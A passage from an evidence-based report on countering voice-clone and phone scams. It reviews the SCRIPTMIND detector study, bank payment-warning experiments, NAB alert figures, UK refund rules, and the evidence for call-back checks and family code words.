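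Warnings during calls raise a privacy problem, because the software has to listen to every conversation and people may object to sending their calls to a company's computers. Running the detector on the phone avoids that, but it means using a smaller model. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on 571 recorded scams in which callers posed as prosecutors. Several of the researchers work for or with the South Korean police. Their best model classified 98% of excerpts correctly. The two best models small enough for a phone got 91% and 94% right, and appear to have flagged about one in eight of the legitimate excerpts. The legitimate excerpts all came from one scenario, a police officer summoning somebody to the station, so the results don't show how often the models would flag a genuine call from a bank or a worried relative.

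The researchers designed a phone app that asks the user's permission before it transcribes a call and lets the user turn it off. It asks only the user, although it transcribes both sides of the conversation.

### The prosecutor experiment

Kim and colleagues also tested how warnings affect people, analysing the answers of 90 adults aged 20 to 59 in three groups of 30. Each person sat in a conference room and used a tablet and headphones to watch a simulated call. In it, an "investigator" from the Seoul prosecutors' office said that police had found bank accounts in the listener's name at a crime scene. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the call might be a scam or a genuine notice.

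One group saw no alert. Another saw a single warning at the fourth of the call's five stages, when the caller asked about bank accounts and balances. Throughout the call, the third group saw a language model's predictions of what the caller would say next, along with the words "Warning!! This is a scam call" and the police logo, and heard an alert tone. After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 (certainly an investigator) to 7 (certainly a scammer).

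| Stage of the call | No alert | Single warning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. Links the listener to it | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. Sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| 4. Asks for financial details | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. Announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The groups differed significantly only at stages four and five. Kim and colleagues conclude that the language model's warnings raised suspicion and kept it high, while a single warning did no better than none. Their figures don't support the second claim. They compared average suspicion over the whole call, but three of the five scores came before the single warning appeared. At stage five, people who had seen it scored 1.20 points higher than people who had seen no warning (standard error about 0.51, p ≈ 0.02).

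The language model's lead over the single warning was 0.27 points at stage four and 0.10 at stage five, differences that chance could easily produce in groups of 30. The experiment is modest evidence that a warning helps when the caller asks for financial details, and almost no evidence that continuous explanations help further. Even without an alert, people grew more suspicious when the caller asked about their money, but their suspicion then faded, and the warnings mostly kept that from happening.

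Predictions may have an advantage that the ratings do not capture. A scammer can explain away a single alert, for instance with a forged court document, but a phone message that correctly predicts the scammer's next question is harder to explain away. The researchers did not test whether a scammer's explanations work on either kind of warning, and they showed participants only predictions that had turned out to be accurate.

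Participants observed the call without speaking to the caller. They had no money at stake and already knew that the call might be fraudulent, which is why suspicion started above 5. The results show what participants believed, not whether they would have hung up. Every participant heard a scam, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings helped people tell scams from genuine calls or only made them more suspicious. A message is also easier to see on a tablet than on a phone held to the ear, and the app design assumes that people will use the speakerphone.

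### "This voice is AI" or "this call looks like a scam"?

None of these experiments compared an alert about an artificial voice with one about a scam pattern. The argument for the scam-pattern alert is that it also covers human callers, as does a warning that names the request. An alert about an artificial voice would miss human callers, and it would go off whenever a clinic or an airline used an automated assistant. People would soon learn that it usually didn't mean danger, as they did with certificate warnings.

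An AI alert would be most useful when the caller claims to be someone the listener knows, because an airline may have good reason to use a synthetic voice but a daughter phoning from jail almost never does. If software could reliably detect a cloned voice over a phone line, an alert such as "This may not be your daughter's real voice. Hang up and ring her" would remove the victim's main reason for believing the story.

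A frightened parent who sees only the warning "this voice is AI" still has to work out what to do. In Egelman and colleagues' study, the people who ignored the passive warning knew it had something to do with security but not what to do about it, and the researchers recommend giving users clear choices. On a phone, the equivalent would be a button that ends the call and dials the number already saved for their daughter. The parent could use it without deciding whether the voice was real or remembering the call-back check.

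## Do warnings shown at the moment of payment work?

If nobody ends the scam call, the bank may be the last organisation able to interrupt the fraud. Anyone who pays by bank transfer has to open the bank's app or speak to its staff, which gives the bank a chance to step in without listening to phone calls. In authorised payment fraud, however, the bank sees a genuine customer who wants to make the payment.

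*Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review by the consultancy Axiom Economics for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, reproduces the banking industry's 2024 figures. They show about 186,000 cases of this fraud and losses of £451 million.

| Type of scam | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (goods that never arrive) | 131,447 | £87.1 million | £660 |
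| Investment | 7,767 | £144.4 million | £18,600 |
| Fake police officer or bank employee | 7,202 | £65.9 million | £9,200 |
| Other impersonation | 17,910 | £35.8 million | £2,000 |
| All types, including those not listed | 185,733 | £450.6 million | £2,400 |

A warning about online shopping could therefore prevent many cases while saving little money.

### What a bank can do

The mildest step a bank can take is to show everyone a generic notice about transfer fraud. It can also ask what a payment is for and then show a warning specific to that kind of scam. Finextra's *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* describes British banks using both approaches. Santander UK shows specific warnings to customers who try to pay by transfer for items on Facebook, according to BioCatch. Confirmation of Payee, a British service, checks whether the name a customer types matches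 the name on the account.

If the bank is still unsure after these steps, it can phone the customer, delay the payment, or refuse it. Refusal works even if the customer still believes the scammer, but it does the most harm when the payment is genuine.

### An experiment in a simulated banking app

The most detailed test of payment warnings is *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023), a discussion paper from the University of Nottingham. The Open Banking Implementation Entity, which sets Britain's technical standards for sharing bank data, commissioned and funded it. Akesson and colleagues recruited 15,888 British adults online, and 8,958 completed the three payment tasks. Those who finished were split almost evenly across the eight groups, so people probably dropped out at similar rates whichever version of the app they saw.

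Participants received an invoice for a new kitchen, an offer of a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and a demand for overdue tax. One of these requests, chosen at random for each person, was fraudulent and contained clues, such as an email address that didn't match the sender. Participants gained money by making genuine payments and lost it by paying a fraudster or cancelling a genuine payment. The stakes were small, because £1,000 in the survey was worth £1 in real life.

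The control group saw warnings like those British banks already used. The other groups saw versions that combined three changes:

- **Loss messages** stressed how much money the customer could lose.
- **Exit buttons** offered clear ways to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank.
- **Targeting** meant that the app asked extra questions and showed warnings mainly on payments it judged risky.

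| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Made the genuine payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings (control) | 22% | 57% |
| Loss messages | 18% | 51% |
| Exit buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Loss messages and exit buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Targeting | 23% | 65% |
| Targeting and loss messages | 22% | 67% |
| Targeting and exit buttons | 4% | 50% |
| All three | 6% | 49% |

Targeted warnings with exit buttons cut fraudulent payments by about four-fifths and genuine payments by about an eighth. Loss messages had much weaker effects. Because the control group also saw warnings, the experiment did not test whether an ordinary warning is better than none.

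Discrimination (d′) measures how well people tell fake payment requests from real ones, which helps separate better judgement from caution. If refusing a payment counts as calling it fake, the control group's d′ was about 0.95. Loss messages didn't change it, so they had only made people more cautious. Exit buttons alone raised it slightly, to 1.1, and targeting and exit buttons together raised it to 1.75.

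Much of that last gain is due to the app, which apparently flagged every fraud. For some participants, the app also flagged genuine requests by mistake, which lowered genuine payments by about three percentage points and had no significant effect on fraud. Akesson and colleagues did not test an app that sometimes missed scams, as a real bank's system will. Customers may then take the lack of a warning to mean that a payment is safe.

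The participants were also unusually suspicious. Akesson and colleagues had told them that some payments might not be legitimate, and even the control group refused 43% of the genuine requests. The rewards did not encourage this. A genuine payment earned half its value, and a fraudulent one lost all of it. Cancelling a genuine payment cost the sum in its description, presumably the payment's full value. If q is the chance that a request is fraudulent, then for each pound requested

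expected gain from paying = 0.5(1 − q) − q

expected gain from cancelling = −(1 − q)

Paying is the better choice until q reaches 60%. Akesson and colleagues think they overestimated how many genuine payments the changes would discourage, because their participants had been made suspicious. They may also have overestimated the benefit for the same reason, since a cancel button helps people who have doubts and many real victims have none when they pay.

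The tax demand is the closest of the three scams to a distress call, because it relies on fear. Loss messages had no significant effect on it. Akesson and colleagues suggest that fear of legal trouble outweighed fear of losing money, and the imbalance is probably even greater for a mother who thinks her daughter is in jail. With targeting and exit buttons, the share who paid the fake tax bill fell from 17% to 3%. But the researchers chose scams they could stage online without phone calls, so no caller was telling participants to ignore the buttons.

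The experiment also gives a little evidence about habituation. By the third payment, loss messages no longer had a significant effect, but targeting and exit buttons still cut fraud from 18% to 1%. Each payment took only about seven minutes, so this is weak evidence of how customers would react after seeing the same buttons for years.

### The case for fewer warnings

The Payment Systems Regulator's review argues that banks may do better by warning customers less often. Most payments are genuine, so a warning on every payment slows people down and makes them more likely to ignore warnings. The review suggests removing warnings from low-risk payments and adding clear choices to high-risk ones. It also suggests showing some warnings earlier, such as on the marketplace where the scammer advertises, because people who are about to pay may already be committed and want to finish.

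The review's main direct evidence on targeting payment warnings is the Nottingham experiment, so the review isn't independent support for that result. The experiment supports only part of the argument. Targeting alone led people to make more genuine payments without significantly increasing fraud, which is a good reason to drop needless warnings. But targeting did not make the remaining warnings more effective until Akesson and colleagues added the exit buttons.

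Whether targeted warnings are worth the disruption to genuine customers depends on how accurately the bank chooses which payments to flag. Suppose that one in 20 flagged payments is fraudulent and that the effects of targeting and exit buttons carry over to these payments. Out of 1,000 flagged payments, the warnings would stop nine frauds and hold up about 67 genuine payments. At the average British loss of £2,400, the warnings are worthwhile if each interruption costs a genuine customer less than about £330. If only one in 1,000 flagged payments is fraudulent, that limit falls to about £6. Sending a payment the next day might cost a customer less than that, but missing the deadline on a house purchase would cost much more.

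A trial in Ireland should help to show what a warning ought to contain. Gulesci (2024) registered *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* with colleagues at the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin. They planned to divide 3,000 people equally between four versions of a simulated banking app. One version had no tips, one gave generic fraud tips just before the customer confirmed the payment, one gave tips specific to the scam in each scenario, and one showed a visual warning with a few words about losing money. They planned to record payments in genuine and fraudulent scenarios separately, and to measure people's confidence in their decisions.

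Data collection for the Irish trial was due to end in 2025, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026. According to its registration, the trial can detect an effect of 3.5 percentage points. With 750 people in each group and one fraudulent request each, it could reliably detect only effects of about six points or more, so the researchers are presumably counting on several answers from each person. Loss messages reduced fraud by four points in the Nottingham experiment, an effect that could be near the smallest the Irish trial can detect.

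### What abandoned payments show

National Australia Bank (NAB) has shown customers alerts on real payments since March 2023. Customers may see one if a payment is out of character or looks like an invoice, investment, romance or shopping scam. The bank measures success by the value of payments that customers abandon after an alert. The figures for abandoned payments, in Australian dollars, come from NAB (2024), NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) and a NAB executive quoted by BioCatch.

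| Period | Payments abandoned | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 months, from March 2023 | Over $100 million | About $7 million |
| November and December 2024 | $48.5 million | About $24 million |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | Over $195 million | About $33 million |

The alerts clearly precede a lot of cancellations, but these totals are not the amount of fraud prevented. Some payments were genuine, and iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments* notes that the prompts also catch customers' own mistakes when they set up a new payment. Other customers would have stopped without an alert, and some may have paid the same scammer by another route. If A is the value abandoned, s the share that was fraudulent, b the share of that fraud customers would have abandoned anyway, and r the share of the rest that they later paid by another route, then

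fraud prevented = A × s × (1 − b) × (1 − r)

If $100 million was abandoned and s, b and r were 25%, 40% and 20%, the alerts prevented $12 million of fraud. If the three shares were 80%, 10% and 5%, the alerts prevented $68 million. NAB did not publish any of these shares in these announcements.

The growth in the totals is just as hard to interpret. NAB said its biggest month of 2024 was December, at $26 million. October to December therefore made up at most $74.5 million of the $195 million, and the first three months of 2025 at least $120 million, an average of at least $40 million a month. Better alerts could explain this increase, but so could more scams or more alerts on genuine payments.

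Losses are a better measure. NAB reported that its customers' scam losses were around 17% lower from October 2023 to March 2024 than a year earlier, even though reports of scams rose by around 10%. The comparison is useful because most of the earlier period came before the alerts. But NAB also began removing links from its text messages and blocking payments to some cryptocurrency merchants in July 2023, and either change could have reduced losses.

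A randomised trial could separate these effects. Akesson and colleagues point out that an experiment on live payments might need many millions of them, because fraud is rare and banks don't detect all of it. A trial limited to flagged payments would need far fewer. If 5% of flagged payments went to scammers under the current alert and a new version cut this to 4%, about 6,700 payments in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The bank could assign the two versions at random, so every suspected victim would still get an alert.

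### When the scammer explains the warning away

A victim on the phone can ask the scammer what a warning means. In the interviews with fraud victims in *Mental States*, 53% had seen a warning from the payment platform while paying, 35% had skipped it, and about 12% had asked the scammer about it. The percentages fit a group of 17 people, so the 12% may be only two victims. Their behaviour makes sense, though, because someone who believes the caller is a police officer or a lawyer would see the caller as an expert to ask.

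Scammers can also prepare victims before any warning appears, as Sharon Brightwell's "lawyer" did before she went to the bank. According to a blog post on UK Finance's website, static warnings no longer work because fraudsters coach their victims in advance. The post recommends warnings tailored to each customer's risk, with clear choices. Such warnings would be harder to predict, but the caller could still respond to whatever the victim reads out.

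Gift cards pose the same problem outside banks. Scammers like them because they are easy to buy and their value can be redeemed remotely and anonymously, according to *Consumer Experiences with Gift Card Payment Scams* (DeLiema, Volker and Worley, 2023), which draws on interviews with 27 people who had experienced such a scam. In separate interviews for AARP, some victims described fear, panic and a "loss of reasoning" during the scam, and people in that state are unlikely to read a warning poster by the till.

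Bailey and DeLiema (2022), in *Protecting Retail Customers from Gift Card Payment Scams*, sent a researcher to 23 shops in a large American city to buy $400 to $1,000 of gift cards. Nearly 80% of the shops displayed warning signs, but fewer than half limited the amount, and only five of the purchases involved a manager. Bailey and DeLiema estimate that the shops' existing measures would limit purchases in only about 22% of gift-card frauds. Because the buyer was a researcher, the study tested what the shops did, not whether the signs deterred victims.

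Coaching also limits what a bank can learn by asking questions. If a scammer has told a customer to say "home improvements", the customer will get a warning about builders. Staff might do better to ask whether anyone has told the customer what to say, since a genuine lawyer or police officer has no reason to coach them. Neither the Nottingham experiment nor the design of the Irish trial includes a scammer who can respond, so they can't show which questions still work when a customer has been coached.

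### Delays and refusals

Delaying a payment can help even a victim who believes the story, because it gives them time to discover the fraud. In a fake family emergency, that may not take long. Deborah Del Mastro found out the truth after five hours and Brightwell on the same day, in both cases through contact with the daughter. If their payments had been held overnight, both would probably have kept their money. Investment and romance scams can deceive people for months, so a delay of a day or two would help less unless somebody also spoke to the victim.

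In a survey of 2,000 UK adults published with the payments company Tunic Pay, 75% didn't think that delaying some payments for up to 72 hours was an effective way to prevent fraud, according to Finextra. 73% said the same of making customers call their bank to answer questions. Only a third said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. Tunic Pay's co-founder told FF News that the friction banks have added isn't working much. The survey recorded opinions and self-reported behaviour, so it is weak evidence of whether a delay would stop a scam someone had fallen for.

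Banks have sometimes had little chance to help. *In their own words*, a survey of fraud victims and people who nearly became victims, found that only 2.2% of respondents had avoided fraud by contacting their bank for more information, and that banks stopped a transaction in seven cases. This leaves a large role for interventions that customers don't have to request.

There is some encouraging but weak evidence that refusing payments helps. NAB reports that Australian scam losses linked to cryptocurrency fell by 74% between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, after banks began blocking some payments to high-risk exchanges. But there was no comparison group, and scammers may have asked for other kinds of payment instead. Banks also cannot refuse payments they don't handle, such as the cash Brightwell withdrew and gave to a courier.

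### Who pays when a warning fails

Warnings also affect who bears the loss. From May 2019, a voluntary British code committed banks to refunding blameless victims of authorised payment fraud. Under the code, warnings had to be "understandable, clear, impactful, timely and specific", but each bank was left to interpret this. Finextra reported that the consumer group Which? had found some banks refusing refunds because customers had "ignored" a warning. Which? argued that banks couldn't justify this without evidence that their warnings worked. In a comment on the article, the marketing executive Ketharaman Swaminathan disagreed, saying that warnings are a favour and people must take responsibility for their actions.

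The Nottingham results support Which?, because if people respond weakly to ordinary warnings, tapping through one is poor evidence of carelessness. A customer who ignored a warning that named the exact scam would be harder to defend, unless the scammer had already explained the warning away.

Since October 2024 the UK has required banks and other payment firms to refund fraud victims, up to £85,000 per case. The sending and receiving firms share the cost, and victims got back £112 million in the first nine months, according to Grant Thornton's *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics*. When the rules took effect, they allowed firms to deduct up to £100 from a refund and to reject claims from customers who had been grossly negligent, with exceptions for vulnerable people. Ignoring a warning can therefore still hurt a customer's claim, but to reject the claim the bank has to show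 much more than that the customer saw the warning.

Critics of refunds argue that they make customers less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a customer would pay £5 to avoid the trouble of checking a payment, and a scam would take £2,400. A customer who bears the whole loss should check if the chance of fraud is more than about one in 480, but one who expects to lose only £100 should check only if it is more than one in 20.

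The argument is most convincing for purchase scams, where a buyer may half-suspect that a cheap laptop doesn't exist but pay anyway, hoping for a refund if it doesn't arrive. It is much less convincing for a parent who thinks their child is in jail. People who don't believe they are being defrauded have no reason to think about a refund, and a victim who does think about one has already realized the story is false.

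Supporters of refunds can also argue that a bank that pays for fraud gains from designing better warnings and delaying suspicious transfers. Making the receiving firm share the cost also gives it a reason to close scammers' accounts, which customers can't do. It could be worth accepting that some customers would be less careful if banks prevented more fraud than this added.

Neither side has good evidence yet. In its review, the Payment Systems Regulator does not evaluate the refund rules but says it is committed to an independent evaluation. Comparing the number of reported scams before and after October 2024 would not answer the question, because a right to a refund gives victims a new reason to report. A better test would measure how often customers continue past the same warning, and whether those who know about the refund rules do so more often.

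Ireland offers a rough contrast. Banks there are not automatically liable for scam losses, RTÉ reports, and the Central Bank of Ireland (2026) describes a legal right to a refund only for payments the customer did not authorise. Yet authorised payment fraud rose from 35% of payment fraud by value in 2024 to more than 45%, or €74.8 million, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*, which summarises a central bank review of 4 December 2026. The lack of a general refund has not kept such fraud down, but this doesn't show how careful Irish customers would be if they had one.

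## What should a campaign about voice clones and AI-written phishing contain?

Banks never see some fraudulent payments, such as the cash that Sharon Brightwell gave to a courier, so people also need advice they can follow without a bank's help. In April 2024, a research committee of the US advisory group on scams against older adults recommended five strategies for giving such advice. Congress had directed the FTC to set up the group, and the committee's members came from government, universities, charities and companies. They found few studies that tested scam warnings directly, so they also drew on research about other public messages, especially on health.

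| Strategy | Tests involving scams or phishing | Other research |
|---|---|---|
| Make messages memorable and easy to act on, and send reminders | AARP's 2003 calls, Burke and colleagues' reminders, a phishing tutorial | Memory for pictures and concrete words |
| Explain the benefit of following the advice | One, which found no effect | Health messages (most of the evidence) |
| Take account of people's beliefs and values | Interviews and surveys, but no trial | Psychology of how people interpret events |
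| Teach specific scams and general tactics | AARP's calls, Scheibe and colleagues, Burke and colleagues, one field test | None |
| Improve warnings at the moment of risk | Browser phishing warnings, one experiment on a real payment platform | Attention to warnings, privacy notices |

Within the first strategy, giving people a plan has the best evidence from scam research. In AARP's experiment, people who worked out for themselves how they would end a telemarketer's call were less responsive to a later staged scam. Reminders also have some support, but the committee warns that repetition can backfire. In one study, older adults who repeatedly heard false claims came to remember them as true. The committee therefore suggests repeating the true rule, such as "the government will never tell you to buy gift cards", rather than the scammer's story.

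The advice to explain benefits comes almost entirely from health research, which supports Bada and colleagues' view that a frightening warning also needs a remedy people feel confident about. The one test on scams used fear alone. AARP's research told participants to picture someone in a black ski mask at the door whenever a telemarketer rang, but this did not stop them from engaging with a fraudulent offer later. Health studies also suggest stressing what people gain when the benefit of acting is fairly certain. This suits a call-back check, because a mother who rings her daughter will usually know within a minute that she is safe.

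The committee says no study has settled whether warnings about particular scams work better than warnings about general tactics. Scheibe and colleagues came closest, but their results were mixed.

### Ringing back

A campaign needs to teach the whole call-back check, because fraudsters have an answer to a half-learned version:

1. Say "I'll ring you straight back" and hang up, whatever the caller says.
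2. Ring the person on a number you had before the call.
3. If nobody answers, ring someone who is likely to know where the person is.
4. Pay nothing until the person, or someone you know who has spoken to them, confirms the story.

Calling the relative back on their own number works even against a perfect clone because the check doesn't use the voice as evidence. A fraudster can change the number that appears on an incoming call, but that doesn't change where an outgoing call goes. The main exception is when the fraudster has taken over the relative's number or account. The criminals who posed as US officials got into people's messaging accounts, so people should make an ordinary phone call rather than reply in the chat where a request arrived.

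Callers try to make the check seem pointless, as Brightwell's did by saying the police had her daughter's phone. People should ring the phone anyway, and if it really is lost, the third step still works. If a relative and two other people who could settle the matter each answered 60% of unexpected calls, ringing only the relative would expose a fraud 60% of the time, and ringing all three would expose it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But if nobody answers, the caller's story may seem more plausible, so people need to decide beforehand that getting no answer is not a reason to pay.

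Callers also try to prevent the check by keeping the victim on the line. The US National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* tells people to hang up even if the caller begs them not to. AARP's result about planning is useful here, since a sentence chosen in advance is easier to say than one invented while a child seems to be crying.

"Ring back to check" is dangerous advice unless it says which number to ring. The fraudsters in Ibaraki Prefecture won victims' trust by offering a number to check with, and they named people who return missed calls among the easiest to deceive. When a caller claims to be from their bank, British customers can dial 159 to reach it.

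No trial reviewed so far has measured whether a warning makes people call back. The FTC's committee describes a 2017 field test by Kieffer and Mottola in which people who had learned about scammers' tactics and the value of delaying and checking were much less likely to engage with a fraudulent offer. The committee doesn't know whether the advice to delay contributed.

Surveys of victims suggest that checking is rare. *Why scams still succeed* (2026), which covers research by Australia's Commonwealth Bank with 3,157 people, reports that 87% of scam victims had made no independent check before they realised the truth. Many thought a check unnecessary or didn't know how or where to make one. Nara Prefectural Police (2022) found that 10% of 81 Japanese victims had consulted someone, compared with 38% of 89 people who had avoided a loss. The Japanese survey probably overstates how much consulting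 someone helps, because the police recruited the people who avoided a loss from those who had contacted them for advice, and such people are presumably more inclined than most to ask for help.

### Agreeing a code word

Voice-clone warnings now also recommend that families agree on a code word, which many campaigns call a safe word or safe phrase. Kimberly Hyun, the voice researcher whom Arshad interviewed, thinks every family needs one. The idea is older than voice cloning. A Saitama Prefectural Police leaflet on phone fraud advises families to agree on a word and doesn't mention AI.

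The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends that families agree on a word, phrase or question that an outsider could not guess, which rules out birthdays and pets' names. Family members should share it in person or over an encrypted channel, keep it off social media, change it if anyone hints at it online and use a different one at work. In *AI scams*, Age UK advises never sending it by text. When a caller makes an urgent request, the person who answers should ask for the word.

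A code word works because a clone copies how someone sounds but not what they know. It is stronger than a question about the family dog because the word has never been on the internet. Hany Farid, one of the researchers who tested how well people recognise cloned voices, uses a code word with his wife. He told Scientific American (*Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*) that it is simple and hard to subvert, provided people have "the clarity of mind to remember to ask".

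That condition is a serious weakness. Scammers convinced Jennifer DeStefano that they had kidnapped her 15-year-old daughter. In testimony to the US Senate, she asked how often people stop a loved one in despair to check who they are, and answered "more than likely, never." The person must also get a chance to ask. Deborah Del Mastro heard only a few seconds of her "daughter" before a man cut the voice off. She could have demanded that he get the word from her daughter, but a refusal would not have shown that the call was fake, because a real kidnapper could also refuse.

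Families can also give the word away. One of the magazine's editors suggested a secret question to relatives, and one of them immediately posted the answer in a group text. A fraudster posing as a bank might simply ask for the word, which is presumably why Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* promises that the bank never will. According to LBC's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank*, the British campaign Take Five relies on asking people to pause and think. Another of the magazine's editors avoids the problem with a method few grandparents will want to use. He and his brother share an authenticator app, and one reads out the first three digits of a temporary six-digit code while the other replies with the last three.

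A real relative in trouble may also forget the word. Farid advises couples to ask each other for it now and then, because people forget a word they seldom use. Suppose that half of the distress calls a family receives are fraudulent, that a real relative remembers the word four times in five, and that a fraudster produces it once in a hundred. A caller who gives the right word is then 99% likely to be genuine (0.80 / 0.81). A caller who gets it wrong is 83% likely to be a fraudster (0.99 / 1.19), which leaves a one-in-six chance that the caller is a relative who has forgotten it. The right response to a wrong word is therefore to hang up and ring the relative back, not to dismiss the call.

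### How many families have one

In a September 2025 survey of 1,988 people, 74% agreed that they should set up a code word with their loved ones, but 20% said they had (CommBank, *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?*, 2026). This is an unusually clear gap between intention and action, and even the 20% reported only that they had agreed on a word, not that they remembered it.

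Japanese figures suggest that family agreements such as code words are also rare there. In Osaka Prefecture's 2020 online survey of 1,000 people aged 60 and over, 88 (8.8%) said their family discussed measures against fraud, such as agreeing a code word. The share who had a code word was therefore at most 8.8% in this panel, which was not a representative sample. Yamanashi Prefectural Police (2024) surveyed 65 people defrauded by phone in 2023. About half (51%) had never discussed phone fraud with their families, and about a third had discussed it without deciding what to do. Without the same figures for people who weren't defrauded, the survey can't show that an agreement protects anyone.

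*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) is the study that comes closest to the situation a code word is meant for. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned the voice of one person in each pair and rang the other from what appeared to be that person's number. The recipients found the calls highly persuasive. The pairs thought the scam would work best as a family emergency, and the only immediate defence they could see was a code word that scammers would find hard to guess.

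This study collected people's experiences, and its conclusion about code words is only the participants' opinion, as nobody in the study tested one. The sample is too small to show how often such calls succeed. Even if all seven recipients had complied, the true rate could be as low as about 60%. The participants may also have overlooked the defence of calling the relative's saved number, which would expose a scam call that only displays that number.

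There is a good argument for families having a code word, but no outcome data to support it. Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether families with a code word are less likely to pay a scammer who uses a cloned voice.

A code word also takes more time than ringing back. Suppose two relatives spend ten minutes each choosing a word and practising it. At $30 an hour, their time is worth $10, whereas two adults' share of the reported losses to AI-related distress scams in 2025 was about four cents. Losses are under-reported, and a code word also stops human impostors, but by Cormac Herley's reasoning about the cost of advice, it is hard to justify asking every household to agree on one. It is easier to justify for an older person with savings who lives alone. The call-back check should be the main instruction because it takes almost no preparation and also works against fake bank employees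 and police officers. The code word is most useful where ringing back fails, for example when a relative abroad has really lost their phone and is calling from a stranger's.

### Rewriting the voice-clone warning

The FTC's 2023 warning told a story about a grandson in jail, said not to trust the voice and recommended a call to a known number. A version that makes more use of the evidence might come from a daughter to her mother:

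> If anyone phones and asks you for money, a bank card or a code, hang up and ring them back on the number you already have. Do it even if it sounds like me and I'm crying, because scammers can copy voices now. Ring my phone even if they say I've lost it or tell you to stay on the line. If I don't answer, ring Tom. I'll never mind you checking. Let's try it now. I'll phone you and ask for money, and you hang up on me.

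The table gives the best evidence for each component, including two that happen outside the conversation. All of this evidence is indirect, because no trial has tested this combination or any of its parts with a cloned relative's voice.

| Component | Best evidence | What researchers measured | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request as the trigger | Heiding and colleagues' scam calls | Simulated choices | Moderate |
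| One action | AARP's 2003 calls | Response to a staged scam | Moderate for hanging up, untested for ringing back |
| An agreement made now | Surveys of families and victims | Self-reports | Weak |
| A rehearsal | Roy and colleagues' game | Telling real from fake | Mixed |
| A reminder | Burke and colleagues, Langton and colleagues | Intentions, real payments | Moderate |
| A trusted messenger | Surveys and workshops | Opinions | Weak |
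| A matching prompt at the bank | Akesson and colleagues' app | Simulated payments | Moderate |

The campaign should use a request as the trigger for action, because Heiding and colleagues' results favour a trigger that doesn't depend on the voice, and because most victims suspect nothing. In the CommBank research, 30% of scam victims initially suspected a scam but went ahead anyway. Advice about suspicious calls would have missed the other 70%.

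The 30% are also a reason to pair the trigger with an action, since their suspicion didn't protect them. In a UK survey that Starling Bank used to launch its safe-phrase campaign, 8% said they would send whatever a caller who sounded like a relative asked for, even if the call seemed strange.

In her message, the daughter promises not to take offence, which removes one social reason not to hang up, and names a second person to ring. Families can also add a code word to this agreement. Van Steen and colleagues found that only two of the 17 government campaigns they examined helped people plan when and how to act, so few campaigns have tried anything like this.

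Studies of rehearsal have had conflicting results. ShieldUp! players were still better at recognising scams three weeks later, but practice exercises made no difference at the financial technology company, and extra training didn't improve accuracy in Nigeria. Those exercises mostly taught people to recognise fraud, whereas the daughter asks her mother to practise hanging up, which is what she will have to do if a scammer calls. That gives some reason for optimism, but nobody has tested whether it works.

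The National Cybersecurity Alliance offers a more elaborate rehearsal on its campaign page, *Human vs AI*, which plays three conversations and asks visitors which of them have AI voices. The page advises every visitor to set up a safe word, and asks even those who guess correctly, "could you spot it in a real-life call?" This is a clever use of a detection quiz, because people usually do badly on such tests and the page uses that to persuade them to stop relying on their ears. Visitors can then talk to an AI that may cry or yell at them, in a simulation the Alliance made with the non-profit CivAI.

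The Alliance publishes no results on that page, so readers can't tell how many visitors set up a safe word or still remember it. Its extra suggestion to switch to a video call is also weak. The Alliance reasons that a scammer is less likely to have faked both voice and face, but the finance worker at Arup lost HK$200 million after a video call with faked participants.

Burke and colleagues' results support repeating a lesson at least every few months, so the daughter might make her fake call again each season. Given what the FTC's committee found about false claims, she should repeat the rule and not the scammer's story.

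Some survey evidence suggests that people would welcome such a warning from a relative. CommBank's *A simple conversation could help stop a scam, new CBA research says* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents thought it worthwhile to talk to a loved one about scams. Among victims who had told nobody, 34% said embarrassment had stopped them and 33% had thought it unnecessary. But only a third of Australians in the bank's earlier survey had discussed AI-generated scams with friends or relatives. According to CommBank's *Spotting a scam is only half the battle, new research reveals*, only 4.7% of victims aged 65 and over had spoken to someone before realising they were being scammed. Relatives may therefore need to raise the subject first.

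People without such a relative may be able to turn to a librarian or community worker instead. The ADM+S Centre's *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026) describes *AI & You*, a set of online tools, printed cards and guides that the centre developed with three other organisations for sessions in Australian libraries and community centres. The advice includes agreeing on a safe word and hanging up to check through another channel. In workshops, digital mentors and people who run community classes told the researchers that people learn about AI better through trusted local networks than from news or online modules. This is weak evidence that the approach works better, because the participants teach in such networks themselves. The centre doesn't report whether anyone who used the materials behaved differently afterwards.

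The last component is a prompt at the bank that uses the same words: "Has someone phoned you about this payment? Hang up and ring them on a number you already had." A mother who has forgotten her daughter's advice would see it again just before paying. Akesson and colleagues' results suggest showing the prompt only on risky payments and giving customers a clear way to leave. The FTC's committee also cites an experiment on a real payment platform in which people were less likely to ignore warnings that seemed specific to their transaction. No trial has tested whether matching the bank's words to an earlier warning helps. A scammer could learn the prompt and coach victims through it, but would find it harder to explain away a sentence the victim had already heard from her daughter. Tellers should ask the same question when a customer withdraws a large sum in cash.

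Banks also need an equivalent of a code word, since fraudsters impersonate them. CommBank customers who get a call from someone who claims to be from the bank can trigger a security message in their banking app, which shows whether the caller is genuine.

### Rewriting the phishing warning

A warning about AI-written phishing can be shorter:

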